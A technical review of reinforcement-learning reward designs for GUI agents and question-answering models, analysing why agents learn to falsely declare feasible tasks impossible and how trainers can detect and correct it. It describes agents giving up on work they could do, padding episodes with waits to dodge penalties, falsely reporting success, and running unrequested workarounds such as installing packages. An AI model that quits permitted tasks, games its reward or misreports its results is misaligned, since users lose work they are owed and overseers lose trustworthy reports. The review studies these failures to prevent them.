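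In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) base the reward for abstaining on the other rollouts in the group. Correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, so if a fraction *p* of the attempted answers are correct, an attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average. TIAR gives abstaining the opposite value, 1 − 2*p*, which is +1 if every attempt was wrong, 0 if half were right, and −1 if all were right. The rational threshold for attempting an answer is still a 50% chance of being correct, but the incentive to attempt above it or abstain below it is stronger.

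Putting this value directly into the reward raises the group's average on hard questions, which lowers the advantage of the rare correct answers. When Pan and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. They instead compute advantages from the ordinary three-valued reward and then add 1 − 2*p* to the advantages of abstentions. If every rollout abstains, *p* is undefined and the method adds nothing.

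The evidence for TIAR is weak. TIAR beat the ordinary three-valued reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, and each result comes from a single training run.

For their optimal-stopping method, Davidov and colleagues train a small separate network to estimate, from the language model's internal activations, the chance that the model's current attempt will end in a correct answer. When the estimate falls below a chosen reward for abstaining, the system stops the attempt. That reward is never used to train the language model itself, so abstentions on hard problems can't make it less willing to try easy ones. On the olympiad problems, Qwen2.5's accuracy was 43% when it answered everything. When it abandoned 90% of its attempts, its accuracy on the rest was 91%, compared with 75% for the best baseline.

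A GUI agent could use an estimate of its chance of success to decide when to stop, but not what to tell the user. A low chance might mean that Thunderbird has no unified inbox, or that it has one that this agent is bad at finding.

### What carries over to GUI agents

In both settings, a short action ends the attempt and avoids a lot of work. Refusing a question takes a few words, and FAIL takes one action instead of perhaps 20 steps.

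Abstention should also spread from hard tasks to easy ones in GUI agents, because they use the same weights for every task. Che and colleagues' control run is the best evidence for this mechanism so far. A GUI trainer could repeat it by training two agents on the same tasks, with the reward signal from infeasible tasks switched off for one. If false declarations of infeasibility rise only in the agent that still receives that signal, the signal caused the increase.

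A rising reward curve can hide the damage in either case. In the earlier example, where 30% of tasks are infeasible and the agent succeeds on 10% of feasible ones, an agent that switches from always trying to always issuing FAIL on the first step raises its average reward from 0.07 to 0.30 but stops completing any tasks.

The KL anchor may offer little protection for GUI agents too, because its pull towards earlier behavior should weaken once an agent issues FAIL almost every time, just as it does for refusals. However, Che and colleagues' proof covers only a single decision at the start of a response, while a GUI agent can give up at any step. An agent with a 5% chance of issuing FAIL at each step has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without doing so. A rate that has little effect on short tasks could therefore make the agent abandon most long ones.

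### Where the parallel breaks down

The condition that triggers the collapse described by Che and colleagues doesn't hold under the binary GUI rule. A failed attempt earns 0, so attempting every task can't earn less than 0 on average, and trying a feasible task always earns at least as much as declaring it infeasible. The positive reward for correctly declaring infeasible tasks drives a GUI agent towards FAIL, so the search agents trained with unanswerable questions are a better guide than the penalty rule.

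A penalty for each step can restore the missing condition. If the penalty is 0.01, an attempt takes 20 steps and the agent succeeds 10% of the time, trying a feasible task earns 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 on average, while an immediate FAIL earns −0.01. Training on hard feasible tasks then pushes the agent towards giving up, even if the training set contains no infeasible tasks. A penalty for failed attempts would do the same. If that penalty is *L* and declaring a feasible task infeasible carries no penalty, the agent gains by trying only when its success rate is above *L*/(1 + *L*), as in question answering.

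The groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the abstention trap also behave differently in GUI training. When a group mixes failed attempts with declarations of infeasibility, the binary rule favors declaring only if the task is infeasible. Whether a GUI agent learns to give up therefore depends heavily on the share of infeasible tasks and on the accuracy of the feasibility labels. Question-answering methods such as TruthRL don't need these labels.

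Unlike a language model answering from memory, a GUI agent can also look for evidence, for example by opening a menu to see whether an option is there. This ability doesn't prevent a collapse by itself. Zhang and colleagues allowed their search agents up to 20 turns, and the ones trained from scratch still learned to refuse. Searching helps only if it increases the agent's reward, which OSWorld's rule for infeasible tasks doesn't ensure.

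The published GUI evidence neither confirms the parallel nor rules it out. By the earlier estimates, neither model in the *ZeroGUI* runs made more correct infeasibility declarations at the end than at the start, but the researchers did not count false ones.

### Why TIAR's rule would reward surrender

"I don't know" and FAIL also mean different things. "I don't know" is an accurate response from a model that always gets the question wrong. FAIL is a claim that the task can't be done in the software, which may be false even if the agent always fails at the task.

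TIAR's reward would ignore this difference. Suppose a trainer applied it unchanged to groups of eight rollouts, in which three declare the task infeasible and five attempt it:

| Task | Successful attempts | Amount TIAR adds for declaring | Total advantage of each declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | 0 of 5 | +1.0 | +2.29 |
| Feasible, unsolved so far | 0 of 5 | +1.0 | +2.29 |
| Feasible, hard | 1 of 5 | +0.6 | +1.14 |
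| Feasible, moderate | 2 of 5 | +0.2 | +0.36 |
| Feasible, easy | 4 of 5 | −0.6 | −1.14 |

Under TIAR, a false declaration on an unsolved feasible task would get the same advantage as a correct declaration on an infeasible one, whereas under the binary GUI rule it would get an advantage of 0. TIAR would therefore add the strongest possible push towards giving up on the feasible tasks that the agent has yet to solve.

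If an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task, a group of five attempts has no successes 77% of the time. Training on each of those groups would make the agent more likely to give up on a task that it can sometimes do.

The rewards in *KARL* and *BAPO* have the same weakness, since both reward abstention when a group has no correct answer. BAPO's delay would carry over better to GUI agents. A trainer could withhold the reward for infeasibility declarations until completions on feasible tasks stop improving, and still use feasibility labels to decide which declarations earn it.

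## Changing the reward when false declarations rise

When an agent starts declaring feasible tasks infeasible, a trainer should check the task labels first, then the judge, then any penalty per step, and change the reward for declarations only if the problem remains. Penalizing false declarations can also punish truthful ones if the labels are wrong, and it misses false ones that the judge accepts.

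### Finding the cause

A person or a stronger agent should check the labels by attempting a sample of the tasks on which the agent has started to issue FAIL, because penalizing FAIL on a broken task would punish a correct answer. Broken tasks may be common enough to explain the rise. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, set aside 128 phone tasks for training and kept only 83 after using a stronger model to check that agents could carry them out, though some of the other 45 may just have been too hard for that model.

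The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a way to automate part of this check. An analysis agent reads each failed trajectory and separates failures of the model from failures of the environment, the task or the verifier (the code that checks the outcome). Only the model's failures become goals for the next round of training.

If the labels turn out to be correct, the trainer should measure how often the judge accepts false declarations on paired tasks, both at the current checkpoint and at one from before the rise. If the acceptance rate rose along with the number of false declarations, the agent has probably found a kind of claim that the judge tends to accept.

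*MMBench-GUI* (2025), a benchmark that covers several platforms, recommends penalizing every superfluous action and ending an episode once further actions are expected to bring too little benefit. This should help agents that needlessly use up their step budget. But where FAIL earns a reward, a step penalty can also make an agent quit early. To test for this, the trainer can resume from a checkpoint saved before false declarations rose, with and without the penalty, using several seeds for each. If false declarations rise only in the runs with the penalty, the penalty is the likely cause.

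Lowering the infeasible share may also be enough, because it lowers the break-even success rate without any new term in the reward.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a false declaration costs *L*, while a correct one still earns 1 and a failed attempt still earns 0. An agent that issues FAIL on its first step then earns *f* − (1 − *f*)*L* on average, where *f* is the infeasible share. Trying earns (1 − *f*)*s*, where *s* is the success rate on feasible tasks. Declaring at once pays more only when

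$$s < \frac{f}{1-f} - L$$

With *f* = 0.30, a penalty of 0.43 lowers the threshold to zero, so even an agent that almost never succeeds gains nothing by giving up immediately. The required penalty is 0.11 when the share is 10% and 1 when it is 50%. The agent may also recognize groups of tasks with a higher share, which require a larger penalty. A penalty of 0.09 would be enough for OSWorld as a whole, but its GIMP tasks would need 0.63.

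The penalty also changes when a late declaration pays. An agent that has searched without success should now issue FAIL only if the probability that the task is infeasible exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*):

| Penalty | Probability of infeasibility needed before declaring |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.43 | 30% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |

If an agent completes 10% of feasible tasks and its only evidence is a failed attempt, it can be only 32% sure that the task is infeasible. A penalty above 0.48 for false declarations would therefore stop it from declaring tasks infeasible unless it finds more specific evidence, such as a list of Thunderbird's folder views without the one the user wants. For an agent that completes 80% of feasible tasks, the penalty would have to exceed 2.14 to have this effect.

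Judge errors raise the penalty needed to remove the incentive for false declarations. Suppose that 10% of tasks are infeasible, that the judge accepts 20% of false declarations and 90% of true ones, and that an accepted declaration earns 1 while a rejected one loses *L*. An agent that immediately declares FAIL on every task then earns 0.27 − 0.73*L* on average. The penalty must be about 0.37 to remove the incentive, compared with 0.11 under a perfect judge, and it also falls on the truthful declarations that the judge wrongly rejects.

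### What the penalty does within a group

Under the binary reward, the agent learns nothing from a group in which no rollout completes a feasible task. With the penalty, it can still learn from such a group. If two of eight rollouts issue FAIL and the other six try but don't complete the task, the two get a reward of −*L* and the six get 0. After normalization, each false declaration has an advantage of −1.73 and each attempt has +0.58.

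Normalization cancels the size of *L* here, as Che and colleagues found for wrong answers. A single false declaration among seven failed attempts gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 10. A trainer who cautiously starts with a small penalty will therefore get the same effect as with a large one in every group that has no completion.

The size matters only when the group also contains a completion. This table assumes one completion, four failed attempts and three false declarations:

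| Penalty | Completion | Failed attempt | False declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.43 | +2.36 | +0.08 | −0.90 |
| 1 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| 4 | +1.15 | +0.67 | −1.28 |

A large penalty for declaring FAIL weakens the training signal from completing the task. At a penalty of 4, a failed attempt gets more than half the advantage of a completed one, so the agent learns to avoid FAIL more than it learns how to succeed.

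Skipping the division by the standard deviation when computing advantages preserves the size of the penalty. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains desktop agents this way, though it doesn't penalize false declarations. With its rule and a penalty of 0.43, two false declarations in a group without completions have a combined advantage of −0.65, while two correct declarations in an infeasible group have +1.5. It therefore takes 2.3 such feasible tasks to offset one infeasible task, which is the ratio of feasible to infeasible tasks when 30% of the training set is infeasible.

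A filter that drops every group without a completion would cancel the benefit, because it discards groups in which the penalty makes the rewards differ. Those groups come from the tasks where false declarations are most likely. A filter that drops only groups with identical rewards keeps them.

### A penalty that shrinks over time

To discourage giving up, Shi and colleagues subtract a penalty from every failed rollout in their method, MobileGUI-RL:

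$$\text{penalty} = \beta\left(1 - \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}\right)$$

With a limit of 25 steps, the penalty is 0.8β for stopping on step 5, 0.2β for stopping on step 20, and zero for running to the limit.

Shi and colleagues penalize "premature termination", which means any early exit from an unfinished task. Their agent ends an episode with one action that reports either success or failure, and the penalty applies in both cases, so it covers false claims of success as well as declarations of infeasibility. They also left tasks that looked impossible out of the training set. They used a language model to simulate the phone's screens as text, and kept only the 436 of 1,251 generated tasks that their base agent could finish in the simulation.

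They trained two models and tested them on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks:

| Model | Before training | Plain binary reward | Tasks in random order | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 31.5% | 35.5% | 34.0% | 44.8% |

The full reward did much better than the plain binary one, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exit penalty. The full reward also multiplies each success by a factor that shrinks with the number of steps, and Shi and colleagues credit this factor for the gain. They don't report how often agents quit early under either reward.

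Their filter may also limit the penalty's effect. They discard groups in which every rollout fails because they say these rollouts all earn 0. But under their formula, failures of different lengths earn different amounts, so these groups could have taught the agent not to quit.

An agent can avoid the penalty by giving up at step 5 and then using its wait action until the step limit. Suppose the trainer keeps a group of eight failures, four that stop at step 5 and four that reach step 25. The short ones get an advantage of −1 and the long ones get +1, even if the long ones did nothing but wait. A penalty tied to the declaration itself doesn't reward stalling in this way. A trainer who prefers the time-based penalty could exclude waits and repeated actions from the step count.

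If a trainer added infeasible tasks and counted correct declarations as successes, the success factor would give the highest reward for issuing FAIL on the first step. The trainer should therefore apply the factor only to completed tasks.

### Ranking failed attempts

*Beyond Success and Failure* proposes LACL-GUI, a method that penalizes some failed rollouts more than others. It compares each failed rollout, screenshot by screenshot, with the shortest successful rollout of the same task to find the step at which they diverge. The penalty increases with the number of steps from that point on.

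The formula is meant to reduce the penalty for attempts that came close, but it also reduces the penalty for agents that quit. An agent that follows the successful path for nine steps and then makes six mistakes gets a count of 7. An agent that issues FAIL on its first step gets 1, the lowest possible count, because its only screenshot matches the successful one. Similarly, the agent in the earlier example that stops at a Theme option gets a smaller penalty than one that goes wrong at the same point but continues for two more steps.

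At the published settings, each step in the count raises a rollout's weight by about 3%, so a failure with a count of 30 gets about 2.4 times the weight of an immediate FAIL. The method also averages over a rollout's steps, which makes the update to each action stronger in short rollouts. The net effect on early declarations is therefore hard to predict.

On 222 OSWorld tasks, used for both training and testing, LACL-GUI scored 50.0%, compared with 47.2% for GRPO and 47.3% for REAL, the method it builds on. On the 93 tasks that the untrained model, REAL and LACL-GUI all failed, attempts averaged 29.9 steps with REAL and 26.7 with LACL-GUI. The drop was largest in GIMP, the program with the most infeasible tasks, where the average fell from 25.0 steps to 5.2. The shorter attempts could reflect less aimless clicking or more giving up, because the results don't show how the attempts ended. The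 GIMP average covers at most six tasks, and in VS Code, which also has many infeasible tasks, failed attempts became longer.

One possible fix is to rank failed attempts by how much of the successful path they covered. An attempt that the agent quits on step one would then rank last.

### Keeping tasks within reach

Another approach is to train on feasible tasks that the agent completes at least occasionally, so that false declarations compete with real successes. Shi and colleagues' results support this. They ordered tasks by the number of steps each took in the text simulation. When they trained on the same tasks in random order, the smaller model scored 5.0 points lower and the larger one 10.8 points lower.

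The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes changing the selection of training tasks as the agent improves. Tasks with intermediate success rates go into an active pool and get the full number of rollouts. Tasks the agent can't yet solve go into a monitoring pool, where they get fewer rollouts, and move to the active pool once some rollouts succeed. This keeps hard tasks available without letting them dominate training.

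An agent that gives up could leave a task stuck in the monitoring pool. If it succeeds on 5% of its real attempts, four rollouts have a 19% chance of including a success. If it declares the task infeasible nine times out of ten, that chance falls to 2%. The trainer should therefore disable FAIL in the monitoring rollouts. Infeasible tasks need separate handling, because a rule based on success rates would treat a task as moderately difficult if the agent sometimes correctly declares it infeasible.

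Chai and colleagues start training from the middle of tasks. They save the state of the environment at points along a stronger model's successful run, then use the agent's success rate to choose how much of the task it practices. If the agent completes less than 25% of its attempts, it practices single actions at selected points and earns a reward of 1 for matching the stronger model's next action. Between 25% and 75%, it starts from a late point and works to the end, and the starting point moves earlier as the agent improves. Above 75%, it attempts the whole task.

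Training on single actions could correct false declarations on tasks that the agent never completes. If two of eight sampled actions match the stronger model's action, any FAIL among the other six gets an advantage of −0.58. In a group of full-task rollouts that all failed, FAIL would get 0 because every rollout would earn the same reward.

However, the method selects points where the agent's sampled actions disagree. If all eight samples issue FAIL, the method skips the point, even though the agent most needs correcting there. It also skips a point where seven samples issue FAIL and one does something else. A trainer could add these points by hand, along with a few demonstrations of the right action in case no sample matches it.

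The agent may also learn that tasks are always feasible once they are under way, because only feasible tasks have successful runs to start from. Starting some runs from states saved after a proper search in the infeasible versions of paired tasks would counter this.

The method needed 56–61% fewer interactions with the environment than standard GRPO. On 60 held-out tasks on mock websites, it raised average success from 47.1% to 57.9%, while standard GRPO ended at 45.8%. On 128 held-out phone tasks, its advantage over GRPO was smaller, 50.2% against 47.7%. Chai and colleagues did not measure infeasibility declarations.

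### Multiplying completion by safety

Penalizing each kind of bad behavior separately can end up rewarding an agent for quitting. Kang and colleagues address this in tasks that the agent can complete safely despite a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up, by multiplying a completion score by a safety score. The safety score is 1 if the agent never triggers the hazard and 0 otherwise. An agent that quits immediately therefore earns 0, whereas it would earn 0.5 if the reward were the average of the two scores.

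On infeasible tasks, a trainer could likewise multiply the credit for a correct declaration by a score that is 0 if the agent changed the user's data. But multiplying the scores doesn't solve the main problem on feasible tasks, because quitting still earns the same 0 as trying and failing. Kang and colleagues also did not use this method in reinforcement learning, which they ran only on tasks without hazards.

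The agent learned when to stop by imitating demonstrations, and the results suggest that a few can be enough. Of the 2,740 trajectories in the training set, 81 showed refusals. The agent avoided 13.0% of attacks on a safety benchmark without those 81 and 66.3% with them. When more refusals replaced the demonstrations of continuing safely, the agent avoided 66.7% of attacks, but its success on OSWorld fell from 49.7% to 43.2%.

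Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised OSWorld success to 54.2% and lowered attack avoidance only to 64.3%. A trainer could try the same sequence for infeasibility, first teaching agents to declare it by demonstration, then running reinforcement learning only on feasible tasks, so that FAIL never earns a reward. The agents might not keep declaring infeasible tasks, though, since a search agent described earlier said "I don't know" much less often after training for correct answers alone. The attack-avoidance figure also counts agents that failed to carry out the harmful action, so it may overstate how much of the stopping behavior survived.

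### A separate feasibility report

A more thorough change is to remove FAIL from training. For question answering, Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and also report its confidence, with the decision to abstain left until deployment. A GUI agent could likewise attempt every task and end by reporting a probability *c* that the task is feasible. The reward would be

$$R = \alpha C + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

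where *C* is 1 if the agent completed the task, *Y* is 1 if the task is feasible, and α sets the weight of completion. The squared term gives the best average score to an agent that reports its true probability. On a feasible task, a report of 0.9 earns 0.99 from this part of the reward and a report of 0.2 earns 0.36. Giving up early earns no extra reward, because completion and the report earn their rewards separately.

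In Che and colleagues' version, *Y* records whether the answer was correct, and α has to be greater than 1 because otherwise a model could gain reward on hard questions by answering worse and reporting low confidence. A feasibility label doesn't depend on how well the agent performs, so any positive α should avoid that problem in the GUI version. The trainer should apply the report's score only to the text of the report, because otherwise a good report would also reinforce whatever clicks came before it.

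At deployment, the developer chooses how high the estimated probability of infeasibility must be before the agent tells the user that a task is impossible. This choice has to account for any difference in the share of infeasible tasks between training and real use. Suppose 30% of training tasks are infeasible but only 3% of real requests are. If the agent's estimates are calibrated to the training tasks, an estimate of 90% should be corrected to 39% in real use. A developer who ignored the difference would pass on many false declarations.

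Che and colleagues tested their version on short factual questions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state, so it isn't clear that having the model write its confidence would work as well.

Confidence estimates help agents decide which results to deliver. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that dropping the least confident 10% of episodes raised the accuracy of the rest by 4.8 percentage points on average. But 28% of the dropped episodes were correct. Low confidence in success doesn't establish that a task is infeasible, though it is a reason to ask for help or try again.

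Two systems that check feasibility separately from the agent's actions have been tested on GUI tasks, both without reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues used 600 pairs of feasible and conflicting instructions to set their conflict detector's threshold. With the full system, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct handled 78% of conflicting instructions correctly, up from 8%, and lost one percentage point on feasible ones. Across five models, the loss on feasible instructions ranged from 0.8 to 4.6 points. These tests covered only single screens.

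*CURA* uses a gate that decides whether a task is feasible before the main agent starts. On OSWorld, the gate refused 20 of 27 infeasible tasks and none of the more than 330 feasible ones. Even with no errors in that many tasks, the true rate of false refusals could be as high as about 0.9%. The gate ran out of turns on 14 tasks and let the agent proceed on those. A gate like this can protect users while a trainer works out what went wrong in training.

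### The cost of overcorrecting

A penalty for false declarations makes every other way of failing score better by comparison. In the group with two false declarations and six failed attempts, all six attempts get +0.58, whether they came close, repeated one click 20 times or falsely reported success. An agent that can't finish may learn to end with DONE instead of FAIL, which is worse for a user who trusts the report.

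Many agents already tend to do this. In *CURA*, 64 of 71 failures ended with a claim that the task was complete. The seven infeasible tasks that the gate missed took an average of 31 steps and cost $0.37 each, compared with one step and less than a cent for each correct refusal. An agent with no acceptable way to stop may also try workarounds that nobody requested, like the agents mentioned earlier that installed packages or ran disk commands.

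Penalizing false reports of success as heavily as false declarations removes the incentive to switch from one to the other. Running out of steps would then be the only failure without a penalty, which encourages loops. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists repetitive loops among its agent's recurring errors and describes a separate training stage that scores single steps and subtracts a penalty for repeated actions. A visual judge distinguishes unproductive loops from purposeful exploration, which matters here because a proper search can involve opening many similar menus.

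A trainer could also add a final action, with a reward of 0, that means "I couldn't do this" and makes no claim about feasibility. This would give an agent that has failed a truthful way to stop. Agents might use it to quit early, especially if steps are penalized, so the trainer would have to track its use alongside that of FAIL.

### Choosing a remedy

The trainer should test one change at a time, starting each from the same checkpoint and running it with several seeds. Except for the label checks, these remedies still need testing against measured false-declaration rates.

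| Symptom | Likely cause | Change | Measurement that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find that many "false" declarations are true | Broken tasks or wrong feasible labels | Repair or relabel the tasks and leave the reward alone | The false-declaration rate falls when recomputed with the new labels |
| Some rollouts complete tasks labeled infeasible | Wrong infeasible labels | Relabel the tasks and reward the completions | Completions on those tasks rise |
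| Reward rises, but completions don't | Judge accepts false declarations | Require evidence from a checker or a person | The judge accepts fewer false declarations on paired tasks |
| Declarations come earlier on feasible and infeasible tasks alike | Step costs or efficiency bonuses | Remove them from searches and declarations | Steps before declaring rise, and false declarations fall |
| First-step declarations rise at every level of difficulty | Infeasible share too high | Add feasible versions of the same instructions | First-step declarations fall on both versions |
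| False declarations cluster on tasks without completions | No learning signal in those groups | Penalize false declarations, or practice from saved states | On held-out hard tasks, false declarations fall and completions rise |
| Failed attempts get longer, but completions don't rise | Padding to avoid a time-based penalty | Tie the penalty to the declaration | Waits and repeated actions fall |
| Correct declarations fall, and false reports of success rise | Penalty too strong, or normalization hides its size | Reduce it, skip the division by the standard deviation, and penalize false success | Correct declarations recover without a new rise in false ones |
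| Feasibility reports are accurate in testing but not in use | Different infeasible share among real requests | Adjust the probabilities and the threshold | Reports match outcomes on a reviewed sample of real requests |
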